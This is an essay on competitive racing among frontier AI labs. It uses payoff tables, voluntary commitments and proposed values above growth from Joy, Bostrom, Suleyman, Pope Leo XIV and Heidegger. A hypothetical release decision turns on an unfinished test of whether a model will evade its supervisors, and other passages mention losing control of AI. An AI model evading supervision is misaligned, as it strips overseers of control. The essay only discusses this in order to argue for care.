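# Shared values, voluntary commitments and the race to build AI

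## What racing is and what a shared value would have to change

Frontier labs are the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. In late 2026 the four leading labs are all American: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Meta and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, are somewhat further behind. Leaders of these labs say that AI could do great harm if its makers are careless, and that competition pushes them to hurry. Developers are racing when the fear that a rival will overtake them makes them move faster, or take less care, than they otherwise would.

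One proposed remedy for racing is a shared moral value. If researchers and executives all ranked the same aim above growth (the expansion of a company, an economy or a technology's power for its own sake), they might stop racing without being forced to. Some supporters add that this aim has to come from the humanistic traditions out of which the technology grew. Critics usually reply that competition defeats good intentions unless somebody enforces rules. Both positions depend on assumptions about how competition affects a well-meaning company.

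### What the labs compete for

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists the prizes in the AI race: artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as able as the most competent people at every kind of mental work), AI that can improve itself, talented staff, the best models, and models that merely score best on tests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a race for market share and investors' cash.

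AI companies are taking in a great deal of money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes). The filing behind that figure also lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. That is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. A company with commitments that large has to keep growing to meet them, whatever its managers value.

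The two leaders are also very close. In November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) rated them equal on model capability and valued each at well over a trillion dollars.

### How competition wears down care

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain how racing happens in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. Care takes money and time, because a careful developer tests its system, studies how people might misuse it, and delays or abandons a release that fails. Being first is often an advantage, because the first company can lock in customers who would find it a nuisance to switch, and can secure scarce chips and staff. So one company trims its testing to gain a few months. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim too. Once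 they have all done so, their positions are roughly unchanged but their products are riskier. A narrow gap between the front-runners makes this worse, because a small saving of time can then change who leads.

Racing in this sense is narrower than competing. Askell and colleagues point out that companies could agree on a minimum of care and still compete on everything else, and that some competition that hurts companies, such as price wars, benefits the public. Competition also doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. Those pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can rarely judge how safe a model is and much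 of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Latecomers can also copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that advantage outweighs the benefit of being first, companies have much less reason to race. Askell and colleagues concede this and present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases.

Racing is hard to measure because nobody can observe the pace a lab would have chosen without rivals. The closest evidence is testimony from insiders. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said pausing its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Insiders know the pressures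 on their company well, but they also have reasons to blame those pressures for the company's choices.

An experiment can avoid that difficulty, but it is less realistic. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players each run an imaginary company. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and every unsafe move raises the chance that the company loses all its winnings at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move, and that players were influenced by their opponent's last move. Their choices reflected a fear of losing ground as well as an appetite for risk, at least in a game with no real companies at stake.

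### Two games

The simplest model of the trap is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Suppose Lab A and Lab B must each choose to be careful or fast. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these values to lay out the reasoning of people who favour racing.

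| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A does better by going fast in both cases, and so does B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A would still do better by going fast even if it were certain that B would be careful.

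If both labs came to rank the safe arrival of AI above their own growth, each would value outrunning a careful rival less, because its own haste would have created the danger. We can represent this by lowering that payoff from 4 to 2. The bottom right cell, where both labs rush, stays the same, assuming that once a rival is rushing, most of the danger exists anyway and holding back mainly gives the rival the lead.

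| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A fast** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, often called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if it is confident that the others will. A lab now does best by taking care if the other lab does (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), but it still does best by speeding if the other speeds (2 rather than 0). Even two completely sincere labs can therefore keep racing because each expects the other to race.

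The tables also show roughly how strong the value has to be. It must take more than one point off a lab's score for beating a careful rival, or the lab will still be tempted to go fast. If it also took more than two points off the score when both go fast, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Both labs must hold the value. If only A changes its ranking, B still goes fast, and A, foreseeing this, goes fast too.

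Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that the labs see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. That description fits the second table better than the first, because in a real prisoner's dilemma a lab assured of its rival's restraint would still gain by cheating. If the labs are describing themselves honestly, they lack confidence in each other's restraint. Karpf gives a reason to be cautious about their motives, noting that the company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace was winning at the time.

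### How much confidence is enough

Askell and colleagues give the condition under which care pays. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. Let *a* be A's payoff when both are careful, *b* when only A is, *c* when only B is, and *d* when neither is. Care is the better bet when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

With the first table's payoffs, this requires *p* > 2, which is impossible for a probability. With the second table's payoffs, it requires 3*p* > 2, so A must be more than two-thirds sure of B. That threshold depends on the illustrative payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones.

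More rivals make the condition harder to meet. Each of the four leading labs has three rivals. If each rival keeps its word with probability 0.9, and their decisions are independent, all three do so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If a single defector is enough to restart the race, that is just above the two-thirds needed. Adding a fourth, equally trustworthy rival lowers the probability to 66%, just below the threshold. If the rivals would instead all keep their word or all break it together, the probability rises back to 90%.

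Under the same inequality, cooperation can also become more attractive without a change of values. This happens when mutual care brings more benefit, when a lab that holds back alone loses less, or when a general rush looks more disastrous. Labs that deal with one another for years can also reward restraint and punish its absence, even if they are purely selfish. Askell and colleagues note that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

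### Whether AI is an arms race

Many politicians and some lab leaders describe AI development as an arms race, chiefly between the United States and China. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. This language reflects a belief that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everybody else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and a rushed winner might lose control of its own AI. They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and for racing together from 2 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with their numbers, racing and being careful both have a payoff of 3 against a careful rival, and racing still has the higher payoff against a rival who races. Something outside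 these payoffs, such as a value, would have to break the tie.

They also argued in 2025 that a race to AGI had not begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, staff moved freely between labs and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. They worried that talk of a race might start one. The researcher Katja Grace had argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023) that "the winner may be advanced AI itself", and compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person's sprint could drown everyone. By contrast, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead, on which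 capabilities, by how much and for how long.

These objections are strongest against the idea of a finish line that one state crosses first. Companies can race without a finish line. They may simply be trying to stay ahead year after year, and the revenue figures are reason enough to do that.

### Values, promises and rules

A value is an aim that somebody holds, and rivals cannot see it directly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, opens with the "core belief" that AI should "maximize human empowerment". If the belief is sincere, it changes OpenAI's own payoffs, but it won't change rivals' confidence in OpenAI until they have grounds to think it is sincere.

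A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or contract obliges its maker to keep. A shared value changes the payoffs, while a promise is meant to raise *p*. A lab can promise to hold back unilaterally, whatever its rivals do, or conditionally, only if named others do the same. A conditional promise lets the lab avoid the 0 in the table if it learns in time that one of the others has stopped holding back. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) similarly divides its plan into a step Anthropic commits to taking alone, admitting outside evaluators, and limits on the pace of progress, which depend on other companies and governments. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, contains a looser condition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The clause doesn't say who decides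 whether a rival qualifies.

An enforced rule penalizes labs for breaking it, so neither lab has to change what it wants. In the first table, a penalty of more than 2 points for going fast makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. Enforcement requires verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping its promise, and a conditional commitment needs it as much as a law does. Amodei proposes that evaluators with access like an employee's do this checking inside each company. As Constantin observes, OpenAI's November call for shared limits on AI capability doesn't specify who would check compliance or what the penalty would be, so for now it is an invitation to exchange promises.

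A value may also lead people to ask for rules. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced development without stopping it. They did not promise to slow down themselves. A shared value could matter a good deal in this way even if it alone never led any lab to hold back.

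The case for a shared value therefore depends on three questions. Do rival developers share any aim that they actually rank above growth? Where could such an aim come from, and does it have to come from the humanistic traditions behind the technology? Would labs that held it behave differently, given that both can still choose to go fast even in the second table?

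## The case for a value above growth

Proposals that technologists should rank something above growth predate today's frontier labs. The people who have made them include a software engineer, a philosopher, several economists, a Microsoft executive and a pope. They disagree about which value should come first, who has to adopt it and how adopting it would slow anyone down, though a few did not intend it to.

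### Growth as the problem

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would soon let small groups, or machines that copy themselves, do as much damage as only states could do before. Joy argued that people therefore had to find "alternative outlets for our creative forces, beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth", a line quoted in Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"*. Borrowing from the Dalai Lama, Joy proposed replacing growth with compassion and a sense of responsibility for everyone. Scientists and engineers would swear to this in something like the Hippocratic oath, and would then practise "relinquishment", giving up the pursuit of knowledge too dangerous to have. Joy didn't expect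 an oath to be enough, so the essay also calls for scientists willing to blow the whistle and for inspections like those proposed for biological weapons.

Critics answered Joy within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismisses relinquishment as unrealistic. Another difficulty, raised in the Oregon State questions, is what we should tell later generations who end up poorer than their parents because we curtailed the technology that drives growth. Joy replies that growth has not brought unmixed happiness, but that is little help to people who are still short of food or medicine.

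Post-growth economists avoid part of that problem because they object to the pursuit of gross domestic product (GDP) only in wealthy countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this thinking to AI. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the economy needs aligning first, because developers who build AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would be training it to pursue growth too. They propose instead the goal of "enough for all within planetary boundaries", where the boundaries are limits on climate change, pollution and other strains on the Earth.

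Much of their programme is aimed at governments and company owners. Developers would satisfice, which means accepting a result that is good enough, instead of optimising as they do now. They would favour tools that leave people in charge over agents that act on their own, and society would govern AI as a commons, a resource its users manage together. Caps on resources would deal with the rebound effect, in which a factory that becomes more efficient produces more and so saves little. Caps are the part of the programme most likely to slow a race, because a limit on the energy available to data centres would hold back every developer at once, including those who reject post-growth economics.

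The argument's weak step is the one from the economy's goal to the AI's goal. Developers train models on text and on rewards for completing tasks, not on GDP. Commercial pressure can still distort training in narrower ways, for instance by leading developers to reward a chatbot for holding people's attention. Post-growth scholars also hold that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, but other economists dispute this. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked for such a threshold in 2013 and did not find one.

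In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo reaches a similar diagnosis from the movement for a steady-state economy, one that stays at a constant size, and calls AI risk the "apex of growth mania". Rollo sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which has adopted a resolution for a moratorium on AGI. The resolution can't stop AI labs elsewhere, but it is at least an example of the value leading to political action.

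AE Studio, a software firm that also does alignment research, wrote *Preserving the Core* for people who build companies. The essay begins with the verse from Mark's gospel about gaining the whole world and losing one's soul. The value it places above growth is avoiding ruin, and its reasoning is partly mathematical. A gamble that usually pays well but sometimes destroys everything looks attractive on average, yet anyone who keeps taking it will probably be ruined eventually. If each new generation of AI models carried a 1% chance of irreversible catastrophe, the chance of getting safely through fifty generations would be about 60% (0.99^50).

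In another thought experiment from the essay, a god offers to cut the odds of a disastrous AGI by one percentage point if you murder the first innocent person you meet. Most people would refuse, even though the expected benefit outweighs one death. On this view, a principle limits what you yourself may do, even when breaking it would produce a better total outcome. A lab that treated care as such a principle would be careful even against a reckless rival, and would accept the zero in the payoff table. AE Studio acknowledges that where being first makes fortunes, the most likely winner is "the participant most willing to make such compromises". To remove that advantage, all the participants would need to hold the principle together, and the essay doesn't explain how they would come to do so.

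### The common good

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a value he called the "common good principle", which is that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Developers would commit to it early, while none of them knows who will win and a promise to share the winnings costs little. A company could, for example, keep its ordinary profits and distribute to everybody whatever it earned above some enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. If the losers also get a share, coming first is worth less and each developer can take more care. But a threshold that high would do little to change the ordinary commercial race, because Anthropic's total revenue, at its October 2026 rate, is less than a twelfth of that amount.

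The principle soon gained a wider following. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to draft principles for AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Asilomar AI Principles*, each principle needed 90 percent agreement to be included, and 23 met that threshold. The last is close to Bostrom's, but adds that superintelligence should not serve a single state or organisation. Under the fifth, on race avoidance, teams should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. By 2021, 1,200 AI researchers and 2,500 other people had endorsed the principles, according to Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021).

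The psychologist Joshua Greene told the Future of Life Institute that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness", because it raises everyone's risk to improve the odds of a private gain. The only reason to do it, he argued, is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to you. If he is right, anyone who sincerely puts the common good first has no motive for racing. But a lab might hurry because it believes that its rival's victory would be worse for the world. That motive is unselfish, even if the belief behind it is often mistaken or self-serving, and the common good principle doesn't remove it.

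In *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), Greene also said the point was to establish norms and institutions "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". This was sensible in 2017, when no company sold anything like today's models. Some of Conn's other interviewees already had doubts. Susan Craw, a computing professor, thought a culture of cooperation would suit universities better than companies, which depend on competitive advantage. The philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that there was no single AI community to have a culture, only a mix of programmers, statisticians, roboticists and others.

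Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has taught the subject to a very large online audience, wrote in *Values for the AI Community* (2020) that a shared set of values defines a community, and offered medicine as the model. When two doctors meet, each knows that the other puts patients first, so they trust each other at once and can work together on a hard case. Ng wanted AI practitioners to agree on values so that they could tackle bigger problems, and he did not propose slowing down. His argument is still relevant to racing, because two well-meaning labs in an assurance game lack exactly this confidence in each other. But doctors can also rely on a medical board to take away the licence of a colleague who betrays their shared priorities, and AI researchers have nothing similar.

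### Dignity and human control

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, put the value in corporate terms. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) began by asking what kind of AI the world really wants. His answer, in the newspaper column *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), was AI that remains subordinate to humanity for ever. The column proposed building superintelligence for particular domains to bring practical benefits to billions of people, and rejected a single system that endlessly improves itself towards its own ends. He said he chose humanism because of its history of preserving human dignity. This argument from the tradition's record is weaker than Martin Heidegger's claim that only the tradition in which modern technology arose can change our relation to it.

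Suleyman proposes a value that a company adopts and applies through the design of its systems. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control first, even if that meant less than maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman as calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". A lab that follows this value gives up some competitive strength when it leaves out a dangerous ability. But the announcement also brought a new competitor into the race, which puts more pressure on the others however humane its designs are. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up, after the company renegotiated its deal with OpenAI.

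Pope Leo XIV went further in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of teaching document a pope can issue. *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) covered its presentation at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, where Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the speakers. Leo had signed the text ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which Leo XIII set out what employers and states owed to workers in the Industrial Revolution. The new encyclical applies the main ideas of the same Catholic social teaching to AI: justice, solidarity, the dignity of work, and the principle that the world's resources are meant for everyone.

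Leo explicitly ranks human dignity and the common good above the economic order, writing that "the human person is an end, not a means", so higher profits can't justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs. Leo also declares it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions in war to AI systems, and wants a chain of command that makes clear who ordered each strike. Leo blames a "culture of power" for the AI race.

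In the encyclical, Leo asks developers, and the politicians who regulate them, to slow down and reflect, and to work for the betterment of humanity ahead of their own profit or power. This is an appeal to conscience, but Leo writes that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", because society also needs strong laws, independent oversight and informed users. He adds that a more moral AI is not enough either "if that morality is determined by a few". The best-known recent statement of a value above growth is therefore also a demand for enforced rules, and anyone who cites it only in support of voluntary restraint leaves out half of its argument.

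American conservatives also argue for values above growth, but such values need not discourage a race to build AI. In the Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, puts human dignity, the family and secure work above efficiency. He asks lawmakers for age checks, more transparency and protection against dominant firms. The same programme calls for more competition between AI companies and for AI that serves national defence. A developer could accept all of it and still try to beat its domestic rivals and China.

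### How a value could reach a company's decisions

A conviction can slow a lab down only if it changes what somebody does, most directly by leading them to refuse work. When Ng asked readers what the AI community stood for, the replies filled 55 pages. *Values for the AI Community, Part 2* (Ng, 2020) quotes one from Cecilia Cheung of the British Computer Society, who said the foundation should be "refusal to participate in works that would bring harm", whatever the political pressure or the money on offer. Refusal has more effect when a whole profession shares the value behind it. If one engineer refuses, the delay lasts only until the company finds a replacement, but if most qualified engineers share the conviction, the company may not find one.

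People can also act on a value by choosing their employer. Shahar Avin, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Conn in 2017 that AI skills were scarce enough for researchers to make demands about openness and the choice of projects as well as about salary and snacks. Another of Ng's correspondents, at a large company, dreamed of escaping "the corporate shackles" for something meaningful. Employers know that people want this. Suleyman ends a mission statement, in which he promises AI that stays controllable and "amplifies human potential", by inviting interested readers to get in touch. Recruitment gives a lab a selfish reason to be careful, or at least to appear careful. The effect on the race is harder to predict, because talented people who move to the most careful lab also make that lab faster. The bargaining power of researchers and engineers may also be shrinking. Rollo notes that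 Claude already writes about 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and a company that depends less on its engineers loses less if they refuse to work on something.

Researchers care what their peers think of them. Avin gave the example of open publication, which had become a norm among the labs and was putting more secretive companies under pressure to publish too, even though that meant giving ideas away. If researchers came to admire a well-judged delay as they admire a record score, a lab would gain standing by holding back. But the publication norm gave way once more money was at stake. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4, citing competition as one of its reasons.

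Finally, a value can affect what a chief executive can defend to the board. A chief executive who proposes a delay has to explain the lost sales. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company affects. This protects a board that accepts a delay but doesn't oblige it to accept one, because the directors decide how to rank those interests. The harder question from a director will be whether rivals will use the time to overtake. That question is much easier to answer if the rivals' executives have publicly accepted the same priority and their boards have heard the same argument. Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* describes Suleyman's task as balancing commercial pressure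 against safety and a willingness to stop if humanity is at risk. Microsoft can afford such a stop more easily than a company that sells only AI.

### An unfinished safety test

Many critics think values like these are too vague to guide anybody. Mind Matters called the Asilomar principles "a few vague ethical aspirations". John Havens, who led an AI ethics programme at the engineers' association IEEE, told Conn that he loved the sentiment of the principle on cooperation but wanted to know the next step. Ng conceded the point after reading all those replies, saying that one person might take compassion to mean mentoring a student, while another might take it to mean adjusting an algorithm to reduce hate speech.

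We can test the objection on an ordinary decision. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on the first of the month. Its staff have finished every safety test except one, which checks whether the model will evade the people supervising it. That test needs three more weeks, and a rival will probably release a comparable model in two. Nobody has found anything wrong so far. A lab that values growth most will release the model on schedule, before finishing the test.

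The Asilomar principle on race avoidance gives the clearest answer. Skipping the test because of the rival is cutting a corner, so the lab should wait. It should also call the rival and propose that both finish equivalent tests, so that waiting would put the lab at less of a disadvantage. AE Studio's principle requires the lab to wait whatever the rival does if the test bears on ruin, as a test for evading supervision plausibly does. It would not require the lab to wait for an unfinished test of the model's tax advice. Suleyman's humanism leads to the same delay because human control is its first commitment, but it might let the lab release a narrower product without the untested abilities in the meantime.

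Bostrom's principle takes more calculation, because the lab would have to estimate both the benefits users lose by waiting three weeks and the risk a release poses to everyone, including people who will never use the model. Two honest people could disagree about those estimates. A post-growth economist would ask whether the existing model is good enough for its users, and if so would see no reason to hurry. Joy's question comes before training, when the lab could still decide not to create the dangerous ability. On release day, his oath mainly obliges an engineer who thinks the launch is reckless to say so in public.

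Leo's answer is that three weeks of extra profit doesn't justify the risk, and that the executives who would earn it should not be the only judges. Leo also wants an independent overseer who can see that the test is unfinished and has the power to hold the release. Under Thayer's programme, which emphasises transparency, the lab would at least tell the public about the missing result, but nothing in the programme determines the release date. Ng's proposal doesn't yet resolve the case, because the community would first have to discuss and agree on how to handle cases like this one.

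So most of these values do favour waiting, and the charge of vagueness is overstated in this case. They shift the burden of proof to the people who want to release the model, who must show that it is safe enough. Before, the people who wanted to wait had to show that it was dangerous. But the values don't determine when testing should stop. When the three weeks are up, somebody can always propose another test. "The patient's wellbeing" is just as vague as "the common good". Medical researchers cope by writing down, before a drug trial starts, what they will measure and what result will count as success. A lab could likewise decide which tests a model must pass before training it, when no launch date is influencing anyone's judgement.

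Vagueness does more harm between companies than inside them. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* objects that, without transparency, the public has to trust technology elites to resolve the principles' ambiguities reasonably. Rival labs are in the same position. A lab that says it serves humanity could release a model on the first of the month or three weeks later and claim either way to have kept its word, so its rivals can't tell from its behavior whether it did. If it had promised not to release a model before finishing the supervision test and publishing the result, they could catch it breaking that promise.

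## Whether the value must come from the tradition that built the technology

Suleyman chose humanism for its record, so another tradition with a good record might do as well. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) held a much stronger view. In a 1966 interview with the news magazine Der Spiegel, published at his request only after his death, he said that a reversal of the technological age could start only in the place where that age began. He thought that Zen Buddhism and other Eastern experiences of the world could not bring it about, and that Europeans would have to take up their own tradition again in a new way.

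Heidegger was not talking about companies in competition, so anyone who applies his argument to the AI race has to add a premise. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Modern technology rests on a way of seeing in which everything counts as a resource.
2. That way of seeing developed in Europe, out of Greek philosophy.
3. Better tools and better management cannot free people from it, so their thinking has to change.
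4. Thinking changes only through thought that has the same origin.
5. AI developers race because they see the world in this way (the added premise).
6. Therefore a value that could stop the race has to come from the European tradition.

### Everything as a resource

The fullest account of this way of seeing comes from Heidegger's 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*. He contrasts an old wooden bridge, which joins the banks of the Rhine and leaves the river as it was, with a hydroelectric plant, which turns the river into a supplier of water power. Even the scenic Rhine, he adds, is now something the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups. Heidegger calls things seen this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock waiting to be used, and the way of seeing "enframing". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of a forest, which people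 may see as sacred or simply as a supply of wood. The danger is that they lose the ability to see it as sacred.

People also become stock, as in Heidegger's example of a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works for a timber industry. That industry supplies paper mills, which supply newspapers, which shape public opinion. Each thing exists for the sake of the next, and the chain never reaches anything worth having for itself. Growth pursued as an end works the same way, since revenue pays for chips, chips make better models, and better models bring in more revenue. Ranking a value above growth would give this chain a final purpose.

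Heidegger's description fits AI companies rather well, since they treat most of what humanity has written as training data. It is less accurate as history. Medieval millers dammed streams and stored the water until they needed it, and Roman miners in Spain brought down hillsides to wash out the gold. Heidegger could answer that those people also had other ways of seeing a river or a hill, and that only modern people are losing them. But plenty of modern people still find forests sacred, including some in the timber trade, so the difference between the ages seems to be one of degree.

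The European origin is also hard to pin down. Heidegger grants that exact physics dates from the seventeenth century and power machinery from the eighteenth, but maintains that the outlook behind both is older. That claim would be hard to refute with any historical finding. AI itself has mixed origins. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, who worked in ninth-century Baghdad, and our numerals come from India. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, working in Japan, published a forerunner of the neural networks that later learned to recognise images.

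Heidegger's view that managing technology can't help creates a problem for his own admirers. He warns against the ambition to get technology "spiritually in hand", because people who want to master technology still treat it as a tool, and so keep the outlook they hope to escape. A campaign to give developers a higher value so that they will slow down is a plan of this sort, since the value is chosen for its effects. He writes that "human achievement alone can never banish" the danger in technology. He hoped for a change that people could prepare for but not bring about by themselves, so a lab could not produce it through a policy.

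Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, takes a more usable idea from Heidegger, that we must at least briefly step back from the growing demand to act at once if we are to see what is happening to us. A racing lab finds that hard. But Thomson's example of nuclear weapons counts against the need for a new way of thinking. Once people recognised that nuclear war could mean extinction, governments settled on not using the weapons, though they went on developing them. American, Soviet and Chinese leaders all held back without sharing a philosophy or rethinking Greek thought.

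The added premise, that labs race because they see everything as a resource, is at most partly true. That outlook may explain why the prizes attract people, but changing it would not give two sincere labs in an assurance game more reason to trust each other.

### What the claim about origin could mean

The argument that the value must come from the tradition that built the technology depends mostly on the premise that thought changes only through thought of the same origin. People who defend this premise conflate three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The causal claim is that only insiders' own values will move insiders. The interpretive claim is that only people in the tradition that made the technology understand it. The normative claim is that only that tradition has the right values.

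The history of reform gives the causal claim some support. American abolitionists did well to quote the Bible and the Declaration of Independence, because their opponents already revered both. But people also learn from other traditions, as Martin Luther King did from Gandhi and Bill Joy did from the Dalai Lama.

Heidegger's defenders could point to what happened to Buddhism in Silicon Valley. In 2007 the Google engineer Chade-Meng Tan began teaching meditation to colleagues, and the subtitle of Tan's later book promised readers a path to success. A practice meant to loosen people's attachments had become a way to get ahead. This is good evidence that companies can absorb a foreign value without changing course. But they can absorb a native one just as easily, as when Suleyman's humanist mission statement also serves as a recruitment notice.

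Who counts as an insider is also no longer obvious. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, about as many of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. A value that appealed only to people who inherited the Greek tradition would not reach many of these researchers.

Heidegger defended the interpretive claim in Der Spiegel with an argument about language. He said that German has a special inner relationship with Greek, and that thinking can no more be translated than poetry can. He also said the French had assured him that they speak German when they begin to think. If he was right, people who work on AI in English and Chinese cannot understand their own field.

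Heidegger's lecture contains a better argument. He says that whatever saves us must be of a higher kind than what is in danger, yet "kindred to it", and he suggests art, because the Greeks used the single word *techne* for both craft and fine art. But this is a kinship between two activities found in every culture, so the argument doesn't confine the remedy to Europe.

East Asian readers have understood Heidegger well enough to use his ideas. Hui's *The Question Concerning Technology In China* describes how warmly Heidegger's critique was received by the Kyoto School, a group of Japanese philosophers, and by Daoists, who compared his idea of letting things be with their ideal of non-action. Heidegger was curious about them in turn. According to Ma's *Heidegger on Eastern/Asian Thought*, over five decades he held out the promise of a dialogue with the East and then "stepped back from the threshold".

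Heidegger does not really make the normative claim, because on his account the European tradition is where the trouble began. A standard objection to the claim is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is any good. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, but chemists accept it because of the evidence. An idea's origin can still be a reason to examine it more closely, as when a tobacco company has paid for a study of smoking. The European record gives reasons for both trust and suspicion, since European thinkers supplied arguments both for abolishing slavery and for keeping it.

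The same objection applies to dismissing Heidegger's argument because of his politics. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and in the interview he agreed that the Germans had a special task in the coming reversal. This does not refute his argument, but it is a good reason to examine closely any part of it that depends on a homeland and a people.

### The humanities against optimisation

A milder claim, that the humanities hold knowledge about values that the builders of AI have neglected, is easier to defend. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas makes the case in secular terms in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He objects to an "optimizing mindset" that he finds among computer scientists, economists and officials. In its moral form, this mindset holds that the right act is the one that most satisfies people's combined preferences. Since preferences are hard to measure,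 governments use wealth as a stand-in and end up guiding policy by GDP. Companies then defend maximising profit as the best way to maximise wealth.

So growth has a moral philosophy behind it. An executive who reasons like this can put growth first and feel public-spirited about it.

Tasioulas thinks the philosophy fails. Adding up preferences would justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators enjoyed it. Preferences also reflect prejudice, bad information and the habits people form under oppression, so in ethics we have to ask what we should prefer. He knows that some philosophers defend repaired versions of the theory, but he objects that leading figures in AI tend to treat a disputed theory as the default.

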